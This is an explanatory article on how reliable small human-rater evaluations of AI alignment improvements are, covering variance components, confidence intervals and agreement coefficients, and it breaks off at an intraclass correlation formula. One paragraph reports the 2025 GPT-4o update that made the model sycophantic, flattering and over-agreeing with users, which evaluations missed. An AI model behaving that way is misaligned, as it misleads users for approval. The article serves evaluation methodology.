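# How Reliable Are Small Human Evaluations of AI Alignment Improvements?

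## Small human evaluations and the claims made from them

AI alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. For a chatbot, that includes giving useful answers and declining to help with serious harm. Developers adjust a model many times towards this goal, and after each adjustment they want to know whether its responses have improved. Automated tests answer this only in part. Open-ended text has no answer key, so researchers still treat human judgment as the reference. They can get it cheaply by asking a few people to rate dozens or hundreds of responses from before and after the change.

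The typical published human evaluation is small in this sense. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 computational linguistics papers in which people judged longer generated texts. Of these, 26 dealt with safety or jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards). Among the papers that gave figures, the median study had three raters and 170 rated samples. Only 9% of the papers reported any statistical metrics, and none used a power calculation (explained below) to choose its sample size.

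### How an evaluation runs

The researchers choose the versions of the model they want to compare, called conditions, and a set of user messages, called prompts. Each version answers every prompt. Raters, who may be crowdworkers, students, specialists or the researchers themselves, then judge the responses.

Human raters can evaluate responses by scoring or comparing them. A rater who scores gives each response a number, for example from 1 to 5 for safety. A rater who compares sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on an alignment training method, includes a comparison study in which three crowdworkers looked at each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which, and chose A, B or a tie, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Scores preserve degrees of quality but depend on how each rater reads the scale, according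 to the review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), while comparisons suit raters who struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently. The rating procedure consists of the instructions, the scale, the order of presentation and the concealment of model names.

At the end, the researchers report either the difference between the two conditions' average scores or how often raters preferred the new model.

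### A published example

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, ran such an evaluation to test Self-MOA, a training method in which a model learns from judgments of safety and helpfulness made by automated scorers instead of people. The researchers removed the existing safety training from four small open models, then retrained one copy of each with Self-MOA and another with PKU-RLHF, a dataset of around 70,000 human-labeled examples. This gave them three versions of each model, including the stripped base version.

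Most of the study's evidence comes from automated scoring. The manual check used five prompts sampled from each of six safety benchmarks, or 30 per model. Four raters with two to three years of experience in AI safety evaluation scored the responses for safety and helpfulness, with one rater judging each response. With four models and three conditions, the check covered 360 responses, each with one safety score and one helpfulness score.

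Saha and colleagues concluded that the manual evaluation confirmed Self-MOA's advantage over PKU-RLHF: 7.94% better on safety and 2.67% better on helpfulness. The safety figure comes from these averages, each over 30 ratings:

| Model | PKU-RLHF | Self-MOA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2.13 | 3.20 | +1.07 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.67 | 3.30 | −0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.37 | 3.83 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.80 | 3.67 | −0.13 |
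| All four | 3.24 | 3.50 | +0.26 |

Self-MOA scored lower than PKU-RLHF on two of the four models. Its overall advantage comes entirely from Gemma 2; across the other three models, PKU-RLHF scored about 0.01 points higher. The percentage improvement also depends on where the scale starts. The paper describes a 1-to-5 scale, but its guidelines for raters run from 0 to 5. If scores are measured from 1 instead of 0, the same ratings make Self-MOA 11.5% better. The gap of 0.26 points is the same wherever the scale starts, but the paper reports no measure of uncertainty for it.

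### The statistical vocabulary

The four differences in the table illustrate such a measure. Their mean is 0.26. Their variance, which describes how widely they scatter around the mean, is the sum of their squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of values. Here it is about 0.42. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, expresses the scatter on the original scale and is 0.64 points.

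The standard error is how much the mean would typically move if someone repeated the study with a fresh sample. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values, so here it is 0.64 / 2 = 0.32. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as much data.

A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error either side of the estimate. In large samples the multiple is 1.96. Here it is 3.18, because four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the interval runs from −0.77 to +1.28. If these four models stand for small models in general, the safety scores are compatible with either a large gain or a substantial loss from Self-MOA relative to PKU-RLHF. The 95% describes the method rather than this one interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals,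 and power* that 95% of the intervals from many valid studies would contain the true effect, while any single interval either contains it or does not.

Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is 0.05 or less. The P value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there is no true difference and every other assumption of the analysis holds. For the four differences, it is about 0.48. Greenland and colleagues stress that the P value tests all the assumptions at once, so a small one can come from a broken protocol or selective reporting as easily as from a real effect. A large P value does not show that the effect is absent or even small.

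Power is the probability, before a study begins, that its test will come out significant if a true effect of a stated size exists. Many studies aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at that level, two studies of the same real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases only one will, which readers tend to mistake for a contradiction. A small evaluation with much lower power will usually miss a modest but real improvement.

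### Four claims from one difference

A developer who reports a difference between two averages may mean any of four things:

- The new model did better on these prompts, in the judgment of these raters.
- It would also do better on new prompts with new raters.
- Its rate of harmful failures is below some limit.
- It is no worse than the old model on some quality the change might have damaged.

Averaged over the four models, Self-MOA received higher safety scores than PKU-RLHF from these raters on these prompts. That claim only describes the recorded scores, while each of the other claims requires an inference beyond them.

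The intended claim is usually about new prompts and raters, since few people care about 30 particular prompts. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for automated benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the score depends on which questions were sampled. When NIST analysed results from 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Human evaluations have an additional source of sampling uncertainty because the raters are a sample too.

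Saha and colleagues published averages but not individual ratings, so readers cannot calculate this wider interval for their study. As a rough check, if the 240 ratings behind the 0.26-point gap were independent, the gap would be statistically significant only if the ratings' standard deviation were about 1 point or less. The ratings may well vary more than that, because a clean refusal can get a 5 and a compliant answer to a dangerous request a 1. Comparing the two responses prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval, but it would not show how much of the remaining variation comes from the prompts and how much from the raters. Separating the variance due to conditions, prompts and raters requires having several people rate the same response.

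An average is a poor guide to the failure rate. A mean of 3.50 over 120 responses could come from ratings that are all 3s and 4s, or from 75 perfect scores and 45 responses at the unsafe end of the scale. Putting an upper limit on the failure rate requires defining a failure and counting how many occur. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When none are seen, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known in medicine as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered the harm in question, but warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

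With 30 prompts and no failures, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 responses with no failures, and Kaur (2026) derives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Rarer harms are much harder to measure. Kaur considers using 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from a rate half as large. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test and to the scoring rule used. A more skilled attacker or a stricter definition of harm would produce a different rate from the same model.

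Developers who say that a safety gain left helpfulness intact are claiming no deterioration. They often support this claim with a non-significant difference, which is a mistake because a study with few ratings will miss most real differences. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers misread a non-significant result as "no effect". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets out the correct procedure for engineers. Before collecting data, the researchers declare a margin, which is the largest loss they would still call "the same". Once they have the data, they compute the confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies above minus that margin.

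*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses the stricter two-sided version, in which the difference must be small in both directions. The study measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that organises its steps. Its margin was 2 percentage points, the smallest difference its authors thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met the standard. One scaffold's overall effect was statistically significant but within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter.

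By this standard, Saha and colleagues have a stronger case on helpfulness than on safety. Their raters scored the Self-MOA version as more helpful than the stripped base version for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.30 points, and the four-value calculation used above gives an interval from about 0.02 to 0.32. That would not count as a loss under any sensible margin, although the researchers did not declare one.

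### Reliability and validity

All of this concerns reliability, which is whether a repeat of the study would give the same answer. Measurement specialists distinguish it from validity, which is whether the study measures the right thing. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer whose readings vary randomly is unreliable, so it cannot be accurate in any useful sense either. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for validity.

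Small studies often don't show whether their ratings are even reliable. Saha and colleagues say they used one rater per response partly to ensure consistency, but a single rating can't show whether different raters would agree. *SHARD* used three raters per pair and reports that all three chose different options in only 1 of 50 cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three people picking at random among A, B and a tie would produce a majority 78% of the time. The study's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is more informative. It was 0.48 for helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would achieve.

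Comparing two models avoids the validity problem only if the measurement error is the same for both, as when a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still measures a change in temperature correctly. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives an example of a measurement that is reliable but invalid: raters may consistently prefer longer answers, whether or not those are more correct. If an alignment change makes responses longer, this preference raises the new model's score but not the old one's. Adding raters with the same preference would make the false improvement look more certain.

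The human and automated helpfulness scores for Self-MOA probably don't measure the same quality. Human raters scored Self-MOA about 4% higher than the stripped base models, while the automated scorer put it 9.4% lower on the paper's six sets of attack prompts. Saha and colleagues explain the automated result by noting that a base model looks helpful when it simply does what a harmful request asks. Under their guidelines, the human raters judged how well a response addressed the prompt, and a rater could reasonably give a thoughtful refusal either a high or a low mark. Neither score is a good guide to how useful the model would be to someone with an ordinary request.

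A validity failure of this general kind reached the public in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare an old and a new version on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered. OpenAI withdrew the update and began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

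## Splitting the variance of ratings among conditions, prompts and raters

A larger study reduces the chance that its particular raters or prompts happened to favour one version of the model, but it cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates how much the chance selection of raters and prompts affects the results, and how much each contributes.

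Generalizability theory comes from educational testing. Its predecessor, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. A student's essay might get a low mark because the topic did not suit the student or because the marker was severe, and the classical error term lumps the two together. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe generalizability theory as an extension that models each source of error separately. They credit its first comprehensive account to Lee Cronbach and three co-authors, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), though Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, traces the essentials to technical reports from 1960 and 1961. The theory uses analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table of numbers into parts that belong to its rows, its columns and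 their combinations.

### Facets and the universe of generalization

The objects of measurement are the things the scores are about, such as the students in an essay exam or the conditions in a human evaluation of a chatbot. A facet is a set of circumstances that could have been different, such as the prompts or the raters. Each facet is a possible source of error because another researcher with the same question might have used different prompts and raters.

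Researchers choose the universe of generalization, which is the full set of prompts and raters about which they want to draw a conclusion. A condition's universe score is the average rating it would receive across that set. Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who would accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as a rater and another who is interested in high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a result for one group may not hold for the other. Researchers running a safety evaluation make a similar choice between, say, biosecurity specialists and ordinary users.

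A facet, such as prompts or raters, is random if the ones in the study represent a larger pool, and fixed if a repeat of the study would use the same ones. Which applies can be debatable. Huebner, Skar and Huang show this in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* with 419 school texts that two raters marked on eight scales, including spelling and organization. If the eight scales cover everything that counts as text quality, they are a fixed facet. If a different set would have served just as well, they are random, and the choice of scales adds error. Treating a facet as fixed raises the reported reliability because the researchers no longer claim that their results generalize beyond the particular prompts, raters or scales in that facet.

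A company that puts every release through the same 50 prompts can reasonably treat prompts as fixed. Treating raters as fixed is harder to defend, because few readers are interested in the views of three particular contractors. At least one facet has to be random. Brennan points out that if a repeat would use the same prompts and the same raters, the error is zero by definition, and no real measurement is that precise.

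In a crossed design, every rater scores every condition's response to every prompt. In a nested design, each prompt might have its own raters, so a low average for one prompt could be due to either a difficult prompt or harsh raters.

The theory divides the work into two steps. A G-study (generalizability study) collects ratings to estimate how much variance each source contributes. A D-study (decision study) uses these estimates to calculate the expected precision of other designs, such as one with twice as many raters. Brennan prefers a fully crossed G-study with many prompts and raters, because researchers can use crossed data to predict how a nested design would perform but often cannot do the reverse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same two steps to pipelines in which language models do the rating. It recommends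 a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment, but advises using the results as a diagnostic rather than a mechanical rule, because they depend on the pilot's prompts and judges.

### The seven components

Textbooks on the theory usually write *p* for persons. In what follows, *c* is the condition, *p* the prompt and *r* the rater. The score that a rater gives to one condition's response to one prompt is then

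X_cpr = μ + ν_c + ν_p + ν_r + ν_cp + ν_cr + ν_pr + ν_cpr,e

where μ is the overall mean and each ν is a deviation that averages zero. The deviations are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single rating is the sum of seven variance components:

σ²(X) = σ²(c) + σ²(p) + σ²(r) + σ²(cp) + σ²(cr) + σ²(pr) + σ²(cpr,e)

| Component | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(c) | Condition | The retrained model gives safer responses on average |
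| σ²(p) | Prompt | Both versions score lower on questions about self-harm than on questions about cooking |
| σ²(r) | Rater | One rater gives everything a point less than the others do |
| σ²(cp) | Condition × prompt | Retraining improves responses to requests for weapons but not to medical questions |
| σ²(cr) | Condition × rater | The retrained model refuses more often, which one rater likes and another dislikes |
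| σ²(pr) | Prompt × rater | A rater with medical training marks down both versions' medical answers |
| σ²(cpr,e) | Everything else | A rater misreads one response |

The last component combines the three-way interaction with noise (the *e* stands for error). No analysis can separate the two with only one rating for each combination of condition, prompt and rater.

σ²(cp) can also include variation between runs of the same model. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a careful answer on one run and a careless one on the next. If each condition has only one response per prompt, all the raters see that same response, and the variation between runs counts as condition × prompt variance. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses Brennan's term "the problem of one"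 for a facet that has a single instance in the data and therefore gets no component of its own. This does little harm when prompts are treated as random, since new prompts would bring new responses as well. But researchers who treat the prompts as fixed, and therefore leave σ²(cp) out of the error, also leave out the variation between runs, so their result will look more precise than it is.

### Estimating the components

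Analysis of variance produces a mean square for each effect. This is the sum of the squared deviations belonging to the effect, divided by its degrees of freedom, which is the number of those deviations that can vary independently. Brennan gives the value that each mean square takes on average in a crossed design. Here are his formulas in the present notation, with the degrees of freedom for a study of 2 conditions, 20 prompts and 3 raters:

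| Effect | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_p σ²(cr) + n_r σ²(cp) + n_p n_r σ²(c) |
| p | 19 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_c σ²(pr) + n_r σ²(cp) + n_c n_r σ²(p) |
| r | 2 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_c σ²(pr) + n_p σ²(cr) + n_c n_p σ²(r) |
| cp | 19 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_r σ²(cp) |
| cr | 2 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_p σ²(cr) |
| pr | 38 | σ²(cpr,e) + n_c σ²(pr) |
| cpr | 38 | σ²(cpr,e) |

We can then estimate each component by subtracting mean squares. The mean square for condition × rater exceeds the one in the bottom row, MS(cpr), by n_p σ²(cr) on average, so the estimate of σ²(cr) is [MS(cr) − MS(cpr)] / n_p. Similarly, the estimate of σ²(cp) is [MS(cp) − MS(cpr)] / n_r.

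Many researchers now fit a mixed model instead, a regression that treats effects such as those of prompts and raters as random draws from a population. NCME demonstrates this with lmer, a function for the statistics language R. It uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variance components that best explain the observed ratings and handles missing data more easily. For a before-and-after comparison, the condition would enter the model as a fixed effect, and the software would report the difference and its standard error directly. The two approaches usually give similar variance components unless one of the components comes out negative.

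### Why the usual coefficients suit many models better than two

A D-study divides each component by the number of prompts, raters or both over which the final score averages. Which components then count as error depends on what the score is for. If only the models' standing relative to each other matters, the error variance consists of the interactions that involve the condition:

σ²(δ) = σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(cr)/n_r + σ²(cpr,e)/(n_p·n_r)

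If the level of the score matters, the difficulty of the prompts and the severity of the raters count as well:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(p)/n_p + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(pr)/(n_p·n_r)

The generalizability coefficient is σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(δ)], and the dependability coefficient is σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(Δ)]. Both range from 0 to 1, and the dependability coefficient is never larger than the generalizability coefficient.

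In Brennan's hypothetical writing test, with three essay prompts and two raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the dependability coefficient is 0.68. Treating the prompts as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient to 0.88 with the same data. A reliability figure for a rating procedure therefore means little unless the investigator states the universe of generalization and the design.

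Such coefficients work well for comparing ways of scoring the same large group. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters of student essays. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI.

But a generalizability coefficient accounts only for the facets included in its calculation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) analysed 330 language-model raters that scored people's symptoms from conversations. Their median Cronbach's alpha, which equals the generalizability coefficient when items are the only facet, was 0.91, so the typical rater scored the different symptoms very consistently. Yet alpha was almost uncorrelated with a rater's validity (0.02), and more of the variance in scores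 came from the rater than from the patient. Agreement between differently worded versions of the same rating task correlated much more strongly with validity (0.71).

Both coefficients have a more basic problem when a study has only two conditions. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in two repeats of the study. That correlation is useful across 30 models, but with two models it is always either 1 or −1. The coefficient also depends on how much the models differ, not just on how precise the ratings are. Suppose the error variance σ²(δ) is 0.035. For a varied group of models whose universe scores have a variance of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.93. For two versions of one model that lie 0.4 points apart, the variance is 0.08 and the coefficient is 0.70, even though the ratings are equally precise. The size of the improvement, in points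 on the scale, and its standard error are more useful to a developer who has made one change to one model.

### The variance of a before-and-after difference

When the same rater scores both versions' responses to the same prompt, the difference between the two scores is

X_1pr − X_2pr = (ν_1 − ν_2) + (ν_1p − ν_2p) + (ν_1r − ν_2r) + (ν_1pr,e − ν_2pr,e)

The terms ν_p, ν_r and ν_pr have gone. A difficult prompt lowers both scores, a severe rater does the same, and so does a rater who is severe about one topic. What remains is the true difference between the versions and three kinds of error. Averaged over all prompts and raters, the difference has the variance

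Var(difference) = 2[σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(cr)/n_r + σ²(cpr,e)/(n_p·n_r)]

This is twice σ²(δ), because each of the two averages contributes its own error. The formula requires only that the prompts and raters be random samples from their universes, so the two versions need not be a random sample of models.

The cancellation is exact only if a severe rater takes the same amount off every score. A lenient rater who already gives the old model a 5, the top of the scale, cannot record an improvement. That rater's gain will be close to zero while a stricter rater's will not, and the difference will appear in σ²(cr).

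### An invented example

In this invented example, three raters each score two versions of a model from 1 to 5 on the same 20 prompts. The variance components are σ²(cp) = 0.20, σ²(cr) = 0.05 and σ²(cpr,e) = 0.50, and the new version scores 0.4 points higher on average.

The variance of the difference is 2[0.20/20 + 0.05/3 + 0.50/60] = 0.07, so its standard error is 0.26. Treating the variance components as known, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.92. This interval includes zero, so the study has not shown that the new version would do better with other prompts and raters.

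The 60 paired ratings come from only 20 prompts and three raters, so they are not independent measurements of the improvement. If one rater prefers the new version's style, that preference affects 20 of the 60 differences. A common shortcut is to treat the ratings as independent anyway. Each paired difference has a variance of 2(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.50) = 1.5, and dividing by 60 gives 0.025, so the standard error shrinks to 0.16. The interval then runs from 0.09 to 0.71, and the same gain looks significant.

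Condition × rater variance is the smallest component, at 0.05, but it contributes the most to the error because the study averages it over only three raters. It makes up almost half of the 0.07 error variance. Even with unlimited prompts, the same three raters would leave a standard error of 0.18.

Treating the raters as fixed removes their term from the standard error, which falls to 0.19. The interval then runs from about 0.02 to 0.78, so the improvement is barely significant for these three people on new prompts. This result is legitimate if the researchers state that it applies only to these three people. Most readers will take "human raters preferred the new model" to mean raters in general.

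Now suppose the company releases a version only if its average safety score is at least 4. Rater severity and prompt difficulty no longer cancel, because the company isn't subtracting one version's average from another's. Let the three remaining components be σ²(p) = 0.60, σ²(r) = 0.15 and σ²(pr) = 0.10. The error variance for one version's average is then 0.035 + 0.60/20 + 0.15/3 + 0.10/60 = 0.117, and the standard error is 0.34. An observed average of 4.3 would be compatible with a universe score well below 4.

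Rater severity also affects the difference if the company hires new raters for the second round. The prompt effects still cancel, but the two averages now reflect the severity of two different panels, which adds 2(0.15/3 + 0.10/60) to the variance of the difference. The standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.42. Researchers who compare this month's ratings with last quarter's often have this design, intentionally or not.

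### Preferences between two responses

When a rater picks the better of two responses, each judgment is already a difference. Score it 1 if the rater prefers the new model, 0 if the rater prefers the old one and 0.5 for a tie. The average score minus one half is the preference margin. Its variance is

Var(margin) = σ²(p)/n_p + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(pr,e)/(n_p·n_r)

Unlike the formula for scores, this one has no factor of 2, and its symbols have different meanings. Here σ²(p) is the variation between prompts in how strongly raters favour the new model, and it corresponds to σ²(cp) for scores. Similarly, σ²(r) is the variation between raters in how strongly they favour the new model, and it corresponds to σ²(cr). Rater severity has no effect because raters don't give absolute scores.

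In another invented study, three raters each judge 20 prompts, and 65% of the judgments favour the new model, with no ties. The total variance of a judgment is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. If the 60 judgments were independent, the standard error would be 0.062, and the margin of 0.15 over an even split would be significant. But if 0.05 of the variance lies between prompts, 0.01 between raters and the remaining 0.1675 in the residual, the standard error is 0.093, and the 95% interval for the share preferring the new model runs from 47% to 83%.

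In comparisons, raters can also favour the response in a particular position. If the new model's response always comes first, a preference for the first response adds to the model's margin, and this bias can't be detected from any of the three components. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomizing the order for AI judges, which turns the bias into noise that averages out, and this also works for human raters.

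### How uncertain the components are

The calculations above assume that the variance components are known. In practice they are estimated, and in a small study some of the estimates are very poor. *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* (Li, 2023) follows Brennan in calling the problem of judging their uncertainty the "Achilles heel" of the theory.

In the 20 × 3 example, the estimate of σ²(cr) depends on three numbers, which are each rater's average gain over the 20 prompts. Gains of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.79 would fit the example. With two conditions, the condition × rater mean square is n_p/2 times the variance of these gains, or about 1.5. This mean square has (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom.

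If the effects follow a normal distribution, a mean square multiplied by its degrees of freedom and divided by its expected value follows a chi-squared distribution. With 2 degrees of freedom, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. Dividing 2 by each limit gives a 95% interval for the expected mean square that runs from about 0.27 to 39 times the estimate, or from 0.41 to 59 in the example.

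If the other components keep their stated values, σ²(cr) could then be anywhere from zero to 2.9, and the standard error of the improvement anywhere from 0.19 to 1.4. The upper end is implausible because ratings on a 1-to-5 scale cannot have a total variance above 4, but three raters' gains alone do not rule it out.

The estimate of the condition component is even less precise. Its mean square has 1 degree of freedom, so the corresponding interval runs from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate. This uncertainty carries over to a generalizability coefficient calculated from two models.

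Satterthwaite's approximation is a standard way to carry some of the uncertainty in the variance estimate into the confidence interval. It assigns the combined variance estimate its own degrees of freedom, about 3.7 in the example. This raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to about 2.9 and widens the interval for the 0.4-point gain to roughly −0.4 to 1.2. A researcher who has to estimate the variance components from the same small study should report something close to this wider interval.

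Li compared four ways of estimating the standard errors of variance components on simulated tests with 100 people and 20 items. All four worked on normally distributed data. On skewed data, the usual formula, which uses mean squares and assumes normality, was off by more than 25%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times and records how much the estimates vary, was the only method that worked on all the types of data, but it needed a different resampling scheme for each component. It is also of limited use with three raters, because drawing three with replacement can produce only ten different panels.

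*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses Bayesian estimation, combining the data with a prior distribution for the variance components. It then calculates both coefficients across the range of plausible component values, so the results show the uncertainty. With three raters, the estimate of σ²(cr) would depend heavily on the prior.

Researchers sometimes treat a small estimated variance component as evidence of reliability. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters independently scored each attribute of models' code and output. The estimated rater variance was 0.0014 against an error variance of 2.8027, and the paper concludes that the raters were highly consistent. Three raters are too few to establish this. More importantly, the rater term in the paper's statistical model captures only how harsh or lenient each rater was overall.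 If the raters disagreed about which pieces of code were good, that would be counted in the much larger error variance.

The better solution is to take the components from a larger G-study that used the same rating procedure and similar raters, prompts and models, and to use the small study only to estimate the improvement itself. The uncertainty is then whether the two studies are similar enough. Condition × rater variance probably depends heavily on what changed between conditions. For example, raters may agree that fewer factual errors are an improvement but disagree about a more cautious tone.

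### Negative estimates

Because σ²(cr) is estimated by subtraction, the estimate can be negative even though a variance cannot. This happens whenever the condition × rater mean square is smaller than the residual mean square. In the invented example, the true value is 0.05, but about 28% of such studies would produce a negative estimate by chance. If the true value were zero, about 62% would.

NCME notes that researchers often set negative variance estimates to zero before a D-study, and mixed-model software such as lmer does not allow estimates below zero. In a small study, this can understate the standard error. Setting σ²(cr) to zero in the example reduces the standard error from 0.26 to 0.19, the same value as when the raters are treated as fixed. The researchers would then be making a claim about raters in general with a standard error that applies only to these three. When the estimate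 of σ²(cr) from three raters is zero, it is safer to recalculate the result with a plausible value from elsewhere.

A negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong, which collecting more ratings would not fix. *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, which is about agreement between medical observers, explains that a negative estimate can arise when one observer's measurements of different subjects are negatively correlated. Something similar could happen if raters try to balance their scores and feel obliged to give a high safety score after several low ones.

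### Binary ratings

Safety raters often give a verdict of safe or unsafe instead of a score. Researchers can code the verdicts as 0 and 1 and use the same formulas, but the variance components then depend on how common failures are. If a response has probability *P* of receiving an "unsafe" verdict, the noise in a single verdict has variance *P*(1 − *P*). This variance is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.02 when *P* is 2%. Components estimated on deliberately provocative prompts will therefore be wrong for ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer.

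Methods for estimating uncertainty also work less well with binary ratings. In Li's simulations with binary data, the usual formula gave a standard error for the item variance component more than twice the correct value.

The alternative is a mixed model for the log-odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). Effects add up on this scale much as they do for scores. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an extension for ratings such as 1 to 5, in which each rater can have their own thresholds between categories. A rater who is reluctant to give a 5 then has a high top threshold, and this reluctance no longer distorts the estimate of the AI model's quality. When failures are rare, raters may call none of the new model's responses unsafe, and its estimated log-odds are then infinite unless a prior keeps them finite.

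The choice of scale also affects whether rater severity cancels. Suppose an alignment change lowers the log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict by 1 for every rater. For a strict rater who called half of the old model's responses unsafe, the rate falls from 50% to 27%. For a lenient rater who started at 5%, it falls to 2%. The same change in log-odds is therefore a drop of 23 percentage points for the strict rater and 3 for the lenient one. If a study reports the drop in the failure rate, that gap counts as condition × rater variance.

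## Differences between raters

Two people who read the same response often score it differently. Researchers usually summarise these differences with a single agreement figure, which does not distinguish disagreements that could reverse the result of a comparison from those that barely affect it.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Some raters are more severe than others. Severity, σ²(r), distorts absolute scores but cancels when the same raters score both versions.

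Raters' standards can also differ in ways that favour one condition. This condition × rater variance, σ²(cr), is the most serious threat to a comparison because adding prompts does not reduce it.

Idiosyncratic reactions to single responses are much less harmful. One rater may object to a joke that another doesn't notice. These reactions belong to σ²(cpr,e) and average out quickly, over both prompts and raters.

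Raters are also inconsistent over time. Random lapses average out just as idiosyncratic reactions do, and researchers can only tell the two apart by asking someone to rate the same response twice. Gradual drift is more dangerous. If a rater becomes stricter over an afternoon, a study that presents all the old model's responses first will make the new model look worse than it is.

### Agreement coefficients

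Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance inflates it, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. In the following invented cases, two raters judge 100 responses and always agree on 90 of them:

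| Responses each rater calls unsafe | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | Raters differ | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The low kappa in the last row is informative because the raters agree on only 1 of the 11 responses that either of them called unsafe. But kappa can also fall when the raters' accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose each rater independently catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half the responses are unsafe, the raters agree on 86% of all responses and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are unsafe, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.23. A successful safety change makes unsafe responses rarer, so kappa may well be lower for the new model than for the old one.

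For ordered scores, a weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that OpenAI's raters gave news summaries on a 7-point scale. Pairs of raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.50 because so many of the scores were 7s. For content coverage, exact agreement was much lower, but the weighted kappa was almost the same, at 0.48.

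Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Researchers choose the measure of disagreement, such as the squared distance between scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, an extension called Fleiss' kappa when several raters all judge every item, and alpha when they do not.

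For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC for one rater = σ²(response) / [σ²(response) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]

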